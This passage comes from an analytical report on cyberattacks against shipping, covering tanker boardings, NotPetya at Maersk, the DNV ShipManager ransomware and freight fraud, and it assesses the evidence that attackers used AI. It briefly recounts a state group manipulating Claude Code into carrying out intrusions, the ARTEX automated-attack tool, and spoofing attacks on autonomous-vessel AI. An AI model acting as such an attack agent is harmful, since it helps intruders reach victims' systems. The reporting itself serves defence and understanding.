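| Intruders reached the propulsion system | Unnamed US officials | Anonymous, and vague about what they could do there |
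| Intruders tampered with the engine | Mehr, quoting one unnamed crew member | Unconfirmed |
| Intruders took control of the ship | Nobody in the US government | A CISA official saw no sign of it |
| Iran was responsible | Suspected by US investigators | No public attribution or evidence |

Mehr published the story a day before the boarding and almost four weeks before the Coast Guard said anything. The agency is close to the Iranian state and might have known early because Iran carried out the attack. But Mehr quoted a crew member, and a phone call from a worried sailor would explain the timing just as well. Reuters noted that Mehr did not say who was thought to be behind the attack. Iranian state media later amplified the story, according to *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack* (Sganga, 2026), while the United States had not attributed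 the breach to anyone. Iran was at war with the United States and would gain from the story whether or not it was responsible.

### The second ship, and then fifty

On 24 August a team boarded a second ship bound for Texas. The FBI said the networks of both ships appeared compromised. The Coast Guard mentioned only the 21 August boarding, and neither agency explained the difference.

Reports disagree about what kind of ship it was. ABC News and Schappert (2026), in *Coast Guard, FBI called in after hackers hit two Texas-bound oil tankers*, called it an oil tanker. Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, called it a liquefied natural gas carrier. The Jerusalem Post's *US probing Iran ties to cyberattack on energy tanker* describes it as a liquefied petroleum gas carrier and adds that both ships were targeted in early August. The blog post on the tanker attacks identifies it as the Kohaku,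 a petroleum gas carrier 227 metres long, and credits the name to Cybernews, the news site that also published Schappert's article. The authorities have not confirmed any of this. Petroleum gas is perhaps the most likely answer, because the account that names the ship describes it that way and because a hurried reporter could easily confuse petroleum gas with natural gas.

In September the crew of a third ship, the Vivit Africa LNG, reported a suspected cyberattack while carrying American gas to Italy, but the evidence is much weaker than in the earlier two cases. The Italian Coast Guard recorded a malfunction and could not identify the cause, according to *Third tanker in a month hit by a suspected cyber incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). The crew told the trade publication Splash247 that attackers had interfered with the ship's cargo pressure and safety systems, which Splash247 did not verify.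 Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's automation, was not yet ready to offer an explanation, according to *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*. The ship headed back west on 18 September with its cargo still aboard.

The Vivit Africa shows why these cases are hard to count. Ship machinery often breaks down, and a crew that has just read about the VL Prosperity will suspect hackers sooner than it would have in July. The crew may be right, but unless someone examines the equipment, a fault and an attack can look the same from the control room.

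The totals are also uncertain. In mid-September American officials said they were tracking cyber threats to nearly 20 ships around the world, and the Coast Guard wanted advance notice if any of them planned to enter an American port. On 23 November the Wall Street Journal reported that up to 50 ships carrying oil, gas, chemicals and other dangerous cargo were believed to have been attacked, and that some had received bomb threats. Iran was a primary suspect and Russia a possible one. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Probes Suspected Iranian Cyberattacks on Up to 50 Ships, WSJ Reports* (2026).

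The rise from two ships to 50 in ten weeks may mean that the campaign grew or that investigators looked at more ships. A ship under a "cyber threat" also hasn't necessarily been "attacked", and officials haven't published the criteria for either list. The authorities have so far publicly confirmed boarding two ships.

### From the office computer to the engine

Shipowners used to keep a ship's email and office computers separate from its bridge equipment and machinery controls. They now connect more of these systems so that staff ashore can track fuel use and plan maintenance. Mark Douglas of Starboard Maritime Intelligence, a former New Zealand naval officer, told Bloomberg that this gives attackers more targets. How easily an attacker who has broken into the email system could reach the engine controls depends on how well the owner has separated the two.

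The separation held in one older case. In February 2019 the US Coast Guard responded to a large ship bound for New York and New Jersey after malicious software had badly slowed its computers. The ship's essential control systems kept working, according to the blog post on the tanker attacks. The Coast Guard then advised operators to divide their ships' networks into separate parts so that an intruder in one would have trouble reaching the next, according to CyberScoop's *After 'significant' malware attack, U.S. Coast Guard issues maritime security advisory*.

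In a 2017 experiment, Naval Dome, an Israeli company that sells protection for ships' systems, attacked equipment on working vessels. Starting from the captain's computer, its engineers reached the electronic chart and shifted the ship's displayed position. They also altered the radar display. Radar is the first thing an officer would use to check a doubtful chart, and that check is much less reliable if one intruder can alter both. In a separate test, the company disabled machinery and interfered with the pumps and steering controls.

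The conditions of the tests limit what they prove. The owners and equipment makers gave permission and supervised. The testers had physical access to the machinery on board, so they did not show that someone could get from the captain's email to the engine. Naval Dome also had a product to sell and announced the results itself. It is reasonable to conclude that on some ships an intruder in the office computers could reach the bridge displays, and that someone already aboard could do more. Nobody has published an experiment in which outsiders took over the engine or steering of a merchant ship on passage without the owner's help.

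Some reported attacks go further than the experiments. The South Korean security firm Cytur counted twice as many maritime cyberattacks in 2025 as in the year before. Most of the increase was in malicious software and floods of traffic aimed at websites. *Maritime Cyberattacks Doubled in 2025* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that a few cases were much worse, involving wrecked equipment, tampered charts and remote control of ballast valves, which keep a ship level. Some of the intruders got in through a supplier ashore, as in the attack on dozens of tankers through the Iranian satellite provider Fanava. Cytur, like Naval Dome, makes money from the problem it describes, and its count depends on which incidents became known.

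Practitioners disagree about how worried to be about attacks on ships. Corey Ranslem, who runs the maritime security group Dryad Global, told Reuters that attacking a ship isn't that difficult. Alex Soukhanov, a licensed captain whose firm works on maritime cybersecurity, told Bloomberg that confirmed attacks are rare but can have a huge impact. Both could be right if most attackers haven't tried, or if most successful intrusions go unnoticed, but there is no good way yet to tell which explanation is correct.

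If an intruder reaches a ship's machinery, engineers can usually still run the engine from controls beside it, and sailors can steer from the steering gear compartment. Svante Einarsson, head of cybersecurity at DNV's ship advisory arm, told Bloomberg that most vessels have other systems their crews can fall back on. He also called the loss of some functions on a large ship with hazardous cargo the "worst case scenario". Switching to manual control takes time, because somebody has to recognise the fault and go below. A drifting tanker has hours to spare in the open Atlantic but may have only a few minutes in a narrow channel near a port, which is probably why the Coast Guard wanted to examine the VL Prosperity while it was still at sea.

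### What AI adds

The Coast Guard and the FBI have not mentioned AI in their public statements on the tankers. They also haven't disclosed how the intruders got in, so outsiders have no basis for inferring that AI was used. Jamming a satellite signal takes a transmitter and a place to put it, which armies already have, so AI is of little help there.

AI could more plausibly help attackers break into a ship's networks than interfere with its navigation signals. Marine equipment is specialised and few hackers know it, so a model that can read technical manuals and write code might save an intruder weeks of study. This is an inference from what models do in other fields. There appears to be no public demonstration of an AI agent getting from a real ship's office network to its engine or steering.

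There is better evidence that attackers can deceive AI on ships than that they use AI to attack ships. Automated steering systems were following false positions before the current generation of AI existed. In 2013 a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals, with permission, to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The yacht turned off course while the chart on the bridge showed it going straight. The team had its equipment on board, which an attacker normally wouldn't. Still, Humphreys and Jahshan Bhatti, who published the experiment in 2017, concluded that modern ships depend crucially on satellite navigation, even if they carry many other good sensors.

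A learned navigation system can have more inputs than an autopilot, since it may also interpret camera images, radar and AIS. This could make it harder to fool, because it can compare more sources, but it also gives an attacker more inputs to falsify. In 2023, Mathew Walter and colleagues at the University of Plymouth tested attacks on the AI of real autonomous vessels and found that several worked, with effects that ranged from slight to severe. The attacks behaved differently at sea than in the laboratory, where conditions are stable. Laboratory results therefore can't establish whether a false input will fool a navigation system at sea, which is a problem both for attackers and for owners testing their systems' safety.

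The larger change may come from having fewer people aboard. Nearly every check described above relies on a person to look out of the window, read a gauge or feel that the engine is running too fast. A ship with no crew has nobody to do this or to take over in the steering compartment, so its designers have to build the checks into the software and keep at least some sensors independent of the network. Bhatti and Humphreys proposed one such check, which detects false GPS signals using sensors that modern ships commonly carry. It would also help crewed ships, because software can compare positions every second of a night watch, which an officer can't do.

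## Why can one supplier's failure stop many ports and ships?

Ports, shipping lines and freight companies buy much of their software and communications from the same suppliers, so a failure at one supplier can affect hundreds of customers on the same day. Those customers usually can't fix it themselves. The costliest published case is NotPetya, malicious software that reached Maersk through an update to a Ukrainian tax program and stopped 17 of its container terminals in June 2017.

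Terminals within a single port often share a system or supplier. The five terminals that closed at Nagoya in 2023 used one system, and a fault at a supplier closed South Carolina's port gates in 2024. Kaleris, the American company behind the best-known terminal operating system (TOS), says several hundred terminals use its software. Shipowners buy their maintenance and crewing programs from a small group of specialists, and one satellite company may connect an owner's whole fleet. CSIS warns that an attack on a single vendor could cause failures at the many ports it serves. But a specialist vendor can afford staff to watch its servers at night, which a small terminal often can't.

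Freight forwarders also depend on each other because thousands of small firms connect to the same central systems. Amar More, whose company Kale Logistics Solutions sells port community systems, told the trade publication The Loadstar that a family-run forwarder may have one basic server and hardly any IT support, yet it exchanges files with airlines, customs and ports. He proposes putting a well-defended community platform between them that can reject an infected file before it reaches anyone else.

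Everybody then depends on the platform. More's company keeps a synchronised second copy at a distant site and says switching to it takes 30 to 35 minutes. This protects well against a fire or a broken server, but less well against malicious software, because a copy that follows the original closely may be damaged too. Nagoya's backups were infected, and Maersk came close to losing every copy of some essential records.

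### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

A.P. Moller-Maersk ran the world's largest container line, Maersk Line, as well as the port operator APM Terminals and the freight forwarder Damco. It used a program called MeDoc to file taxes in Ukraine. Attackers had tampered with MeDoc so that its automatic updates delivered the NotPetya malware to the companies that used it, according to Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017). On 27 June, NotPetya entered Maersk's network through a computer in its Odessa office and spread worldwide, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*.

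Maersk could hardly have avoided using MeDoc. In Maersk's *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), chief executive Søren Skou told investors that the program was the de facto standard for Ukrainian tax returns. He said about 7,000 companies were hit. The CIA blamed Russian military intelligence hackers, who were attacking Ukraine, so Maersk, a Danish shipping line, was probably not the target.

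Maersk shut down its infected networks. As a precaution, it also shut down other systems at its three container businesses, because those systems were connected to one another and to outside partners. Its other six businesses, including oil and tankers, operated normally, and the company kept full control of its ships throughout.

Sources differ on how many Maersk terminals the NotPetya malware hit in 2017. Longreads (2018), summarising Andy Greenberg's investigation for Wired, gives 17 of 76. A Dutch broadcaster quoted by Fortune (2017) on the day of the attack also counted 17, two of them in Rotterdam. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* gives 76, but that was the total number of terminals APM Terminals ran at the time.

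| Date in 2017 | What Maersk recovered |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing yet; staff shut systems down |
| 28 June | Containment of the malicious software |
| 29 June | Bookings from customers with existing accounts |
| 30 June | Online bookings |
| 2 July | Some operations at every terminal |
| 3–9 July | Users and applications, office by office, across 500 locations |
| Mid-July | Normal cargo volumes |

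The largest terminal at the Port of Los Angeles stayed closed from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Skou's statement that the affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days therefore can't be true of all of them. Meanwhile, staff elsewhere arranged shipments over WhatsApp and Twitter and tracked them on Post-it notes.

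Maersk then had to rebuild its computers. According to the logistics research firm Ti Insight, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that it took five weeks. Deloitte was describing all of Maersk's technology, so by ten days the chairman probably meant the time it took to get the company working again.

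Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on a lucky accident. The servers that controlled logins and access copied their records to one another as backup, but NotPetya wiped almost all of them. Greenberg reported that the only intact copy was on a server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Employees carried its hard drive to England by way of Nigeria. The backups protected Maersk against losing any one office, but not against software that hit offices everywhere in the same hour.

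Maersk first estimated the cost of the attack at $200–300 million, then narrowed it to $250–300 million in its *2017 Annual Report* (2018), with the vast majority falling on Maersk Line in the third quarter. The company moved 130,000 fewer containers because of the attack, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Swings to Loss on Cyberattack, Oil Unit Charge*. At the year's average freight rate of $2,005 for a forty-foot container, they would have earned about $261 million, which fits Maersk's explanation that most of the cost was lost revenue. Analysts thought Maersk had also lost bookings for another 260,000 containers. If so, the true cost could be well above Maersk's figure.

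Maersk's volume probably fell further or for longer than its chairman, Snabe, suggested. He said it dropped by only 20 per cent while staff worked by hand. Maersk Line carried about 29,000 forty-foot containers on an average day in 2017, so a shortfall of 130,000 is about four and a half days' volume. A 20 per cent drop over ten days would account for only two. Some of the missing containers may have been twenty-footers, which would narrow the gap.

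These sums cover only Maersk. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, economists at the US Federal Reserve, later studied the companies that NotPetya hit directly and their customers. The customers lost about $7.3 billion in profit, roughly four times what the directly affected firms lost. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered more.

### Ships that kept a copy: ShipManager, 2023

On 7 January 2023, ransomware hit the servers behind ShipManager, a program that shipowners use to plan maintenance, order spare parts and keep crew and safety records. DNV, the Norwegian ship certification company that makes the program, shut down the servers and called the police. It said the attack affected about 70 customers, who together operated around 1,000 ships.

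The ships kept sailing. ShipManager also runs on a computer aboard each vessel and works there without a connection to shore, so engineers could still look up which pump was due for an overhaul and record the work. DNV said no other systems on board were affected. The owners' offices lost their up-to-date view of the fleet, and the ship and office records had to be matched up later.

The attack affected a thousand of the more than 7,000 ships that used DNV's ship software at the time. The rest were probably unaffected because their owners ran the program on their own servers instead of DNV's. If so, the number of victims depended on how many customers shared DNV's servers, which an owner can ask about before an attack.

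A supplier's failure stops its customers at once only when they need its system to take the next step. Maersk and DNV each turned systems off to contain an intrusion. Maersk's shutdown stopped work at some terminals, because a crane driver needs the terminal's system for each new job. Ships using DNV's ShipManager kept sailing, because that software mostly records work the crew would do anyway.

### A hundred ships without a satellite link

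In March 2025 Lab Dookhtegan, a hacktivist group opposed to the Iranian government, said it had cut the communications of 116 Iranian ships. By the group's count, 50 belonged to the National Iranian Tanker Company and 66 to IRISL, the national shipping line, which mainly carries containers and dry cargo. CIR Magazine's *AI exposing maritime sector to greater cyber risk* describes all 116 as tankers, which seems to be a mistake.

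The magazine relies on Cydome, which sells cybersecurity to shipowners. Cydome says the hackers got into the systems of the ships' connectivity provider and from there erased data that the satellite equipment on board needed to work, so the ships lost their internet connection. It says the hackers also took over the telephone service between ship and shore.

The number of ships comes from the attackers, who wanted publicity. Outsiders can't easily check it, because AIS broadcasts go out by a separate radio, and a ship with no satellite link still appears on tracking maps and sails its normal course. The general method is more believable than the exact total, because one provider did serve many of these ships and Cydome's technical description is consistent with the claim. In August 2025 the group announced a second attack, on 39 tankers and 25 cargo ships, and said it got in through the Iranian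 provider Fanava. Either the first repair had left the hackers some access or they had regained it.

If Cydome is right about the erased data, repairs would have taken longer than the attack. DNV could restore its servers in one place, but equipment that loses its software at sea may have to wait for a port and a technician, and the owner must repeat the repair on every ship. Meanwhile, the main difficulty would have been arranging ports, cargo and supplies without email.

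### Data from an acquired company

Concentration also grows when one freight company buys another, because the buyer takes over its computers. On 11 November 2026, Maersk disclosed in *IT security incident* (2026) that an intruder had extracted data from one of its "local legacy systems from a previous acquisition". Maersk said it had found no sign of harm to its other systems or to those of connected customers, and that customers could book as usual.

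Three days earlier, an extortion group called WhiteArmor had claimed an attack on LF Logistics, a Hong Kong company that Maersk bought in 2022, according to *Shipping giant Maersk says recent cyber incident affected legacy system* (Greig, 2026). The group said it held 100 gigabytes of data and gave Maersk 30 days to pay $5 million. Maersk named neither the group nor the subsidiary in its statement.

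Maersk said its findings so far "strongly suggest no sensitive data has been disclosed". But according to *Maersk Reveals Data Breach as Extortion Group Demands $5m* (Muncaster, 2026), WhiteArmor claimed to have driver records, staff accounts, delivery receipts, purchase orders and phone numbers. Neither statement is conclusive, because an extortionist gains by exaggerating and a company in the middle of an investigation may use "sensitive" in a narrow sense.

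This was a small incident compared with 2017. The intruder didn't reach the systems that run ships and terminals, evidently because the old system was separate enough from them. It could have been much worse. That same week, staff at Santos, Brazil's largest port, were scheduling traffic by hand after a ransomware attack. But WhiteArmor seems to be attacking one company after another in the industry. Nick Harris of the cyber-insurance firm Assured told Muncaster that the group's other reported victims included the American companies J.B. Hunt, Ryder and Echo Global Logistics, all of which move goods for many customers.

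### Stolen freight

Thieves can use such records to pose as a company that the cargo's owner already trusts. In the United States, freight brokers often find trucks through online marketplaces called load boards. A criminal who takes over a real haulier's account, or sets up a convincing imitation, can accept a job there, and the warehouse then hands over the goods. The industry calls this strategic theft. The owner may notice only when the delivery fails to arrive.

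The security company Proofpoint reported in November 2025 that it had seen nearly two dozen campaigns against trucking and logistics firms since August. The intruders took control of the firms' computers and used them to bid for real shipments. Proofpoint believed the intruders were working with organised crime groups, which would supply the trucks and buyers that a hacker lacks.

CargoNet, which collects theft reports for insurers and police in the United States and Canada, estimated losses of nearly $725 million in 2025, about 60 per cent more than in 2024. The number of incidents hardly changed, at roughly 3,600, so thieves were stealing more valuable loads. Access to shipment data would help them choose these loads, but so would experience, and the total includes trailers stolen from car parks without the use of computers. The total is therefore an upper limit on losses from cyber-enabled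 theft only among the cases CargoNet knows of, and many victims don't report their losses.

Criminals have sought the codes that drivers need to collect containers from European ports. A code may pass through a shipping line, a forwarder, a haulier and others, any of whom can leak it. Europol reported in 2023 that traffickers had used misappropriated codes to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam. Some of these codes came from hacked systems and some from bribed employees. Even a terminal with excellent security can release a container to the wrong person if a small forwarder has leaked the code.

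Payment fraud exploits the same trust between companies. The fraudster takes over or imitates a business partner's email account and sends a realistic invoice with different bank details. Shipping companies are vulnerable because a ship's agent, owner and fuel supplier may work in three time zones and settle large bills by email. The security company Secureworks tracked one group, apparently based in Nigeria, that tried to steal at least $3.9 million from shipping firms and their customers between June 2017 and January 2018. Across all industries, the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from this type of fraud in 2024. It doesn't publish a separate figure for shipping, so the sector's share is uncertain.

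A single theft or false invoice stops work only at the firms involved, and insurers can absorb the loss. But it also leads to more checking across the industry. A broker who has lost a load to an impostor will phone every haulier, and a terminal that has released the wrong container will ask for more proof at a gate that may already have a queue.

### Fifteen ports at once

In 2019 the Cyber Risk Management project, a Singapore-based research programme that worked with insurers including Lloyd's, published an estimate of the cost of a much larger failure. In its scenario, attackers break into a ship-management company, and malware spreads through the company's ordinary business with ships and ports. The malware disrupts port management, terminal, customs and shipping systems. Ports disconnect to protect themselves, manual work can't keep up, and cargo accumulates.

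In the most extreme version, the software reaches 15 ports in East and Southeast Asia, which handle over 35 per cent of the world's container traffic. Losses come to about $110 billion, of which $101 billion is uninsured. The mildest version costs about $41 billion. The model assumes no physical damage to cranes or ships, so all of these losses come from delay.

CSIS's summary of the study also gives regional losses of $27 billion for Asia, $623 million for Europe and $266 million for North America, which add up to about a quarter of the $110 billion total. Lloyd's announcement of the study lists these as indirect losses, meaning those that spread to trading partners, so they don't conflict with the total. They imply that an Asian port shutdown would cost Europe and North America less than $1 billion combined, which seems low given how much both regions import from Asia.

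Real incidents support the first half of the scenario. NotPetya spread from a supplier to terminals on several continents within hours, and Maersk, DP World and DNV all disconnected systems themselves. There is less evidence for the later steps. DNV is a ship-management supplier, but the ransomware that hit it didn't spread to the ships. None of the incidents with a published cause involved a ship carrying malicious software from one port to the next.

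The scenario's total also looks high beside Maersk's losses. Maersk's 130,000 missing containers were about four and a half days of its normal volume. The company controlled about 15 per cent of the world's container-ship capacity, so the loss was equivalent to roughly two thirds of a day of world container trade. If Maersk lost $300 million, the top of its estimate, and its customers lost four times as much, as the Federal Reserve economists found on average for NotPetya's victims, the total would be $1.5 billion, or about $2.3 billion for each full day of world container trade.

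At that rate, closing ports that handle 35 per cent of world traffic would cost about $0.8 billion a day. Maersk took six days to get every terminal working in some form, and a closure of that length would cost about $5 billion. The cost would reach $110 billion after four and a half months.

The comparison is rough, and it probably understates the cost of a regional shutdown. In 2017 a cargo owner who couldn't book with Maersk could use another shipping line, and a ship that couldn't unload at one terminal could often try another. If 15 of Asia's main ports closed together, the nearest alternatives would be shut or full. Factories that run on small stocks would begin to stop after a few days, so the tenth day would cost more than the first. Clearing the backlog would also take longer, because the ports would all compete for the same ships, trucks and empty containers.

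The cost therefore depends heavily on whether the ports would stay closed together. Maersk's terminals recovered at different speeds even though one company owned them, and ports with different owners, backups and software would probably vary more. The project's figure is best read as the cost of a long closure with almost no alternatives, which no cyberattack has yet caused. A shared supplier makes ports more likely to fail on the same day, but when each one reopened would depend heavily on its own backups and staff.

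## Has AI been used in attacks on the sector?

AI has probably been used in attacks on the sector, but nobody appears to have published a confirmed case. Investigators and AI companies have documented attackers using AI against banks, government bodies and a software supplier's customers, and the same tools could be used against a port or a shipping company. Most claims about AI attacks on the maritime sector rest on weaker evidence, such as a security company's forecast or a rise in attacks while AI was improving.

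The public evidence falls into four grades. The strongest would be confirmed AI use against a maritime target. Confirmed means that a victim, an investigator or the company running the AI model has described the use from evidence it holds. The second grade is confirmed AI use against other targets, with tools that could also be used against this sector. The third is AI use that somebody asserts without showing evidence, and the weakest is a rise in activity that merely coincided with growing AI use. A claim with a low grade may still be true, but there is little reason yet to believe it.

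### Confirmed, but elsewhere

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming agent, into trying to break into roughly 30 organisations worldwide, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). The agent gave advice and also carried out attacks itself. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the authorities and expanded its detection systems, as the law firm Paul, Weiss describes in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The evidence is strong because Anthropic ran the model and could see the group's instructions. The published accounts name no port or shipping company among the targets.

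In the last three months of 2025, attackers were using AI to work faster at researching victims, deceiving people and writing malicious software, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

The group that misused Claude depended on a company that could close its accounts. Attackers using ARTEX, an open-source program that appeared in summer 2026, can avoid that dependence because it works with any large language model, including one they run on their own machines. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and removed it from the internet in October, after criminals had begun using it. Copies and a commercial version still circulate, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*.

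The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using a program called ARTEX since at least August to automate several stages of an intrusion, from researching the victim to taking its data. In some cases they gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one of the FBI's two examples, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, different attackers targeted customers of ConnectWise, an American company that sells backup services.

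Stanton (2026) wrote in *What is ARTEX?* that the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 of the customers' systems. But the FBI's text, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers only to "attempted sign-ins" to them. The FBI's wording is the better guide, and it leaves open how many of the attempts succeeded.

The FBI listed ten sectors that attackers had targeted with ARTEX, including government, energy and manufacturing, but not transport or shipping. The list may be incomplete, and an oil terminal could count as energy. In November, when American ports were reporting large numbers of attempted attacks, Matthews's news report *Cyber Attacks Bombard US Ports With 'Thousands' of Hacks* noted that the FBI had not publicly linked ARTEX to them. The FBI has not said that it looked for a link and found none.

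On 5 December, the FBI issued a wider warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which described campaigns since at least October against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order tells American agencies to use the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI named no victims. Skinner adds that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators.

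Ports could be among these victims. American officials class maritime transport as critical infrastructure, and many US ports are public bodies, including those in Los Angeles, Seattle and North Carolina. But these categories also cover thousands of town halls, water companies and hospitals, so the warnings contain nothing specific about ships or cargo.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the AI programs work faster than people without such tools, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. The NCSC also said that the programs exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs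 make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders, but the agency warned that later versions might be quieter.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements can both be true, because AI-assisted attacks could increase a great deal without changing the total much if most attackers still work without AI. The agency may also have received more reports in the meantime.

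### Emails from the boss

Attackers are most likely to use AI against shipping companies to write deceptive messages, and this use is also the hardest to prove. Bad grammar used to be a common sign of phishing emails, which trick readers into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Katerina Raptaki, a cybersecurity specialist at the shipping company Navios Group, argues in a trends report by Cydome (2026) that AI has removed this warning sign and lets attackers write to multinational crews in their own languages. This is plausible, because one ship may carry sailors with several first languages, and a chatbot can write well in most of them.

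The American figures are consistent with this argument but don't establish it. According to Matthews, the US Coast Guard responded to 42 maritime cyber incidents in 2025, up from 36 in 2024. Phishing played a part in 43 per cent of the 2025 incidents (about 18) and 25 per cent of the 2024 incidents (about 9). The whole increase was in incidents involving phishing, as those without it fell from about 27 to 24.

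Such small counts also vary by chance. If incidents occurred at a steady rate of 39 a year, the annual total would typically vary by about six (the square root of 39), so a rise from 36 to 42 could be chance. A rise from 9 to 18 is harder to attribute to chance, but investigators may have become better at identifying how intrusions began, and new US rules requiring ports to report incidents may have changed which ones they report.

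The published summaries of the Coast Guard's report don't tie the phishing to AI. Murray (2026), in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats*, an article for the service's magazine, describes a scammer who posed by email as a maritime company's chief executive and stole nearly $50,000 with a fake invoice, but doesn't mention AI in connection with the fraud. The Coast Guard's announcement of the report mentions AI only as a defence that the industry is adopting. Attackers have sent the Port of Corpus Christi emails that impersonate senior executives, and nobody has said publicly whether AI wrote them. Criminals were already using false invoices to steal from shipping companies in 2017, before chatbots could write convincing ones.

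Impersonation by phone raises the same difficulty. CIR Magazine reports a 1,600 per cent increase in voice phishing, which it attributes to AI that clones executives' voices, but it gives no starting number, so the number of calls is unknown. People can also impersonate others by phone without AI. Sivesind (2026), in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*, names Scattered Spider, a criminal group that impersonates people by phone to deceive companies' IT help desks, but does not mention cloned voices.

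Data from other industries give a rough idea of how much AI use may have gone unnoticed. *Recent trends in cybersecurity*, published by the accountancy bodies AICPA & CIMA, reports that attackers used AI in 16 per cent of the breaches IBM studied for its 2025 report, mostly for phishing or deepfakes (artificial imitations of a real person's voice or image). At the same rate, about seven of the Coast Guard's 42 incidents would have involved AI. This estimate is loose, because IBM's sample isn't maritime and victims can't always tell whether AI wrote an email. Still, it suggests that the lack of confirmed maritime cases is more because victims don't notice or publish AI use than because attackers avoid it.

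### Where the vendors' figures come from

The most widely repeated maritime statistic comes from CYTUR, a South Korean security firm, which reported that attacks doubled in 2025. Using its own monitoring platform, the firm counted 828 incidents, up 103 per cent from 408 in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). Several publications have reported the figure, but they all draw on the same source, so they do not independently corroborate it.

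The Coast Guard's total for the same year rose by 17 per cent, a sixth of CYTUR's rate. CYTUR covers the whole world and includes attacks on websites, while the Coast Guard counts American incidents reported to it. CYTUR's count may also have risen because the company improved its monitoring platform or watched more places. Without knowing how its coverage changed, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from more attacks and how much from better detection.

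CYTUR's count doesn't show whether attackers used AI. The company did forecast that in 2026 AI would move from assisting attackers to carrying out operations by itself. As evidence it cited a 2025 case in which a China-linked group's AI agents did up to 90 per cent of the work, according to The Waterways Journal's *AI Adds To Growing Maritime Cyberthreats* (2026). That is almost certainly the campaign Anthropic disclosed. The forecast may well be right, but the case CYTUR cited wasn't a maritime one.

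Cydome's figures changed as other people repeated them. Its report states that 83 per cent of phishing emails now use AI, without limiting the figure to shipping, and places Raptaki's remark about multinational crews beside it. CIR Magazine combined the two, reporting that 83 per cent of phishing emails use AI to target multinational crews in their native language. Nobody has published data showing that. The origin of the 83 per cent figure is unclear, and a figure for phishing in general wouldn't show how much of the email reaching ships and ports was written with AI.

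In the same coverage, CIR Magazine credits Cydome with finding that 87 per cent of organisations see AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing risk. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports the same percentage from a survey of people across many industries. The figure reflects respondents' opinions, and "AI-related vulnerabilities" may include flaws in a company's own AI systems as well as attacks by people using AI.

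Cydome claims that attackers weaponise up to 60 per cent of newly disclosed software flaws within 48 hours. CIR Magazine says this covers flaws "on ship, onshore and offshore", but it doesn't describe any sample of ships or flaws behind the figure. Cydome's report does use some maritime material, including operational data, incident records and input from 13 industry leaders, according to Freight News' *Maritime industry's AI vulnerabilities escalating*. It isn't clear whether the 48-hour figure comes from that material. "Weaponised" also usually means that working attack code exists, so the figure doesn't necessarily show that any ship was attacked.

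The timing doesn't fit the explanation well either. CIR Magazine reports that the average gap between the publication of a flaw and an attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2024, then to under two. More than 90% of that drop happened before 2025, the year of the first documented campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but something else must explain most of the change.

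Faster exploitation of technical flaws also matters less if most intruders log in with stolen passwords. In a report covered by the trade news site Marine Link, 69 per cent of observed risks involved compromised user credentials and only 12 per cent involved traditional technical flaws. The report covers remote industrial sites on land as well as ships, so the shares for shipping alone may differ.

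### The Coast Guard's 97 per cent

In a list of trends, Murray writes that "97% of organizations reported an AI-related security incident", but gives no source. If this were true, almost all American ports and shipping companies would have reported one, which would be hard to reconcile with a total of 42 reported incidents in the whole sector.

The line resembles a finding that means something different. IBM (2025) studied data breaches at 600 organisations across many industries for its *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. It reported that 13 per cent had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97 per cent of that group lacked proper controls on who could use their AI. Those percentages correspond to 78 organisations with such breaches, about 76 of which lacked the controls. Leaving out the 13 per cent figure makes the 97 per cent appear to apply to all 600.

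Murray may have had another source, but the match is too close for the line to be quoted as a fact about shipping. IBM's original figure concerns intrusions into the AI systems that companies use, so it doesn't measure how often attackers use AI.

### Forty-five attempts a second

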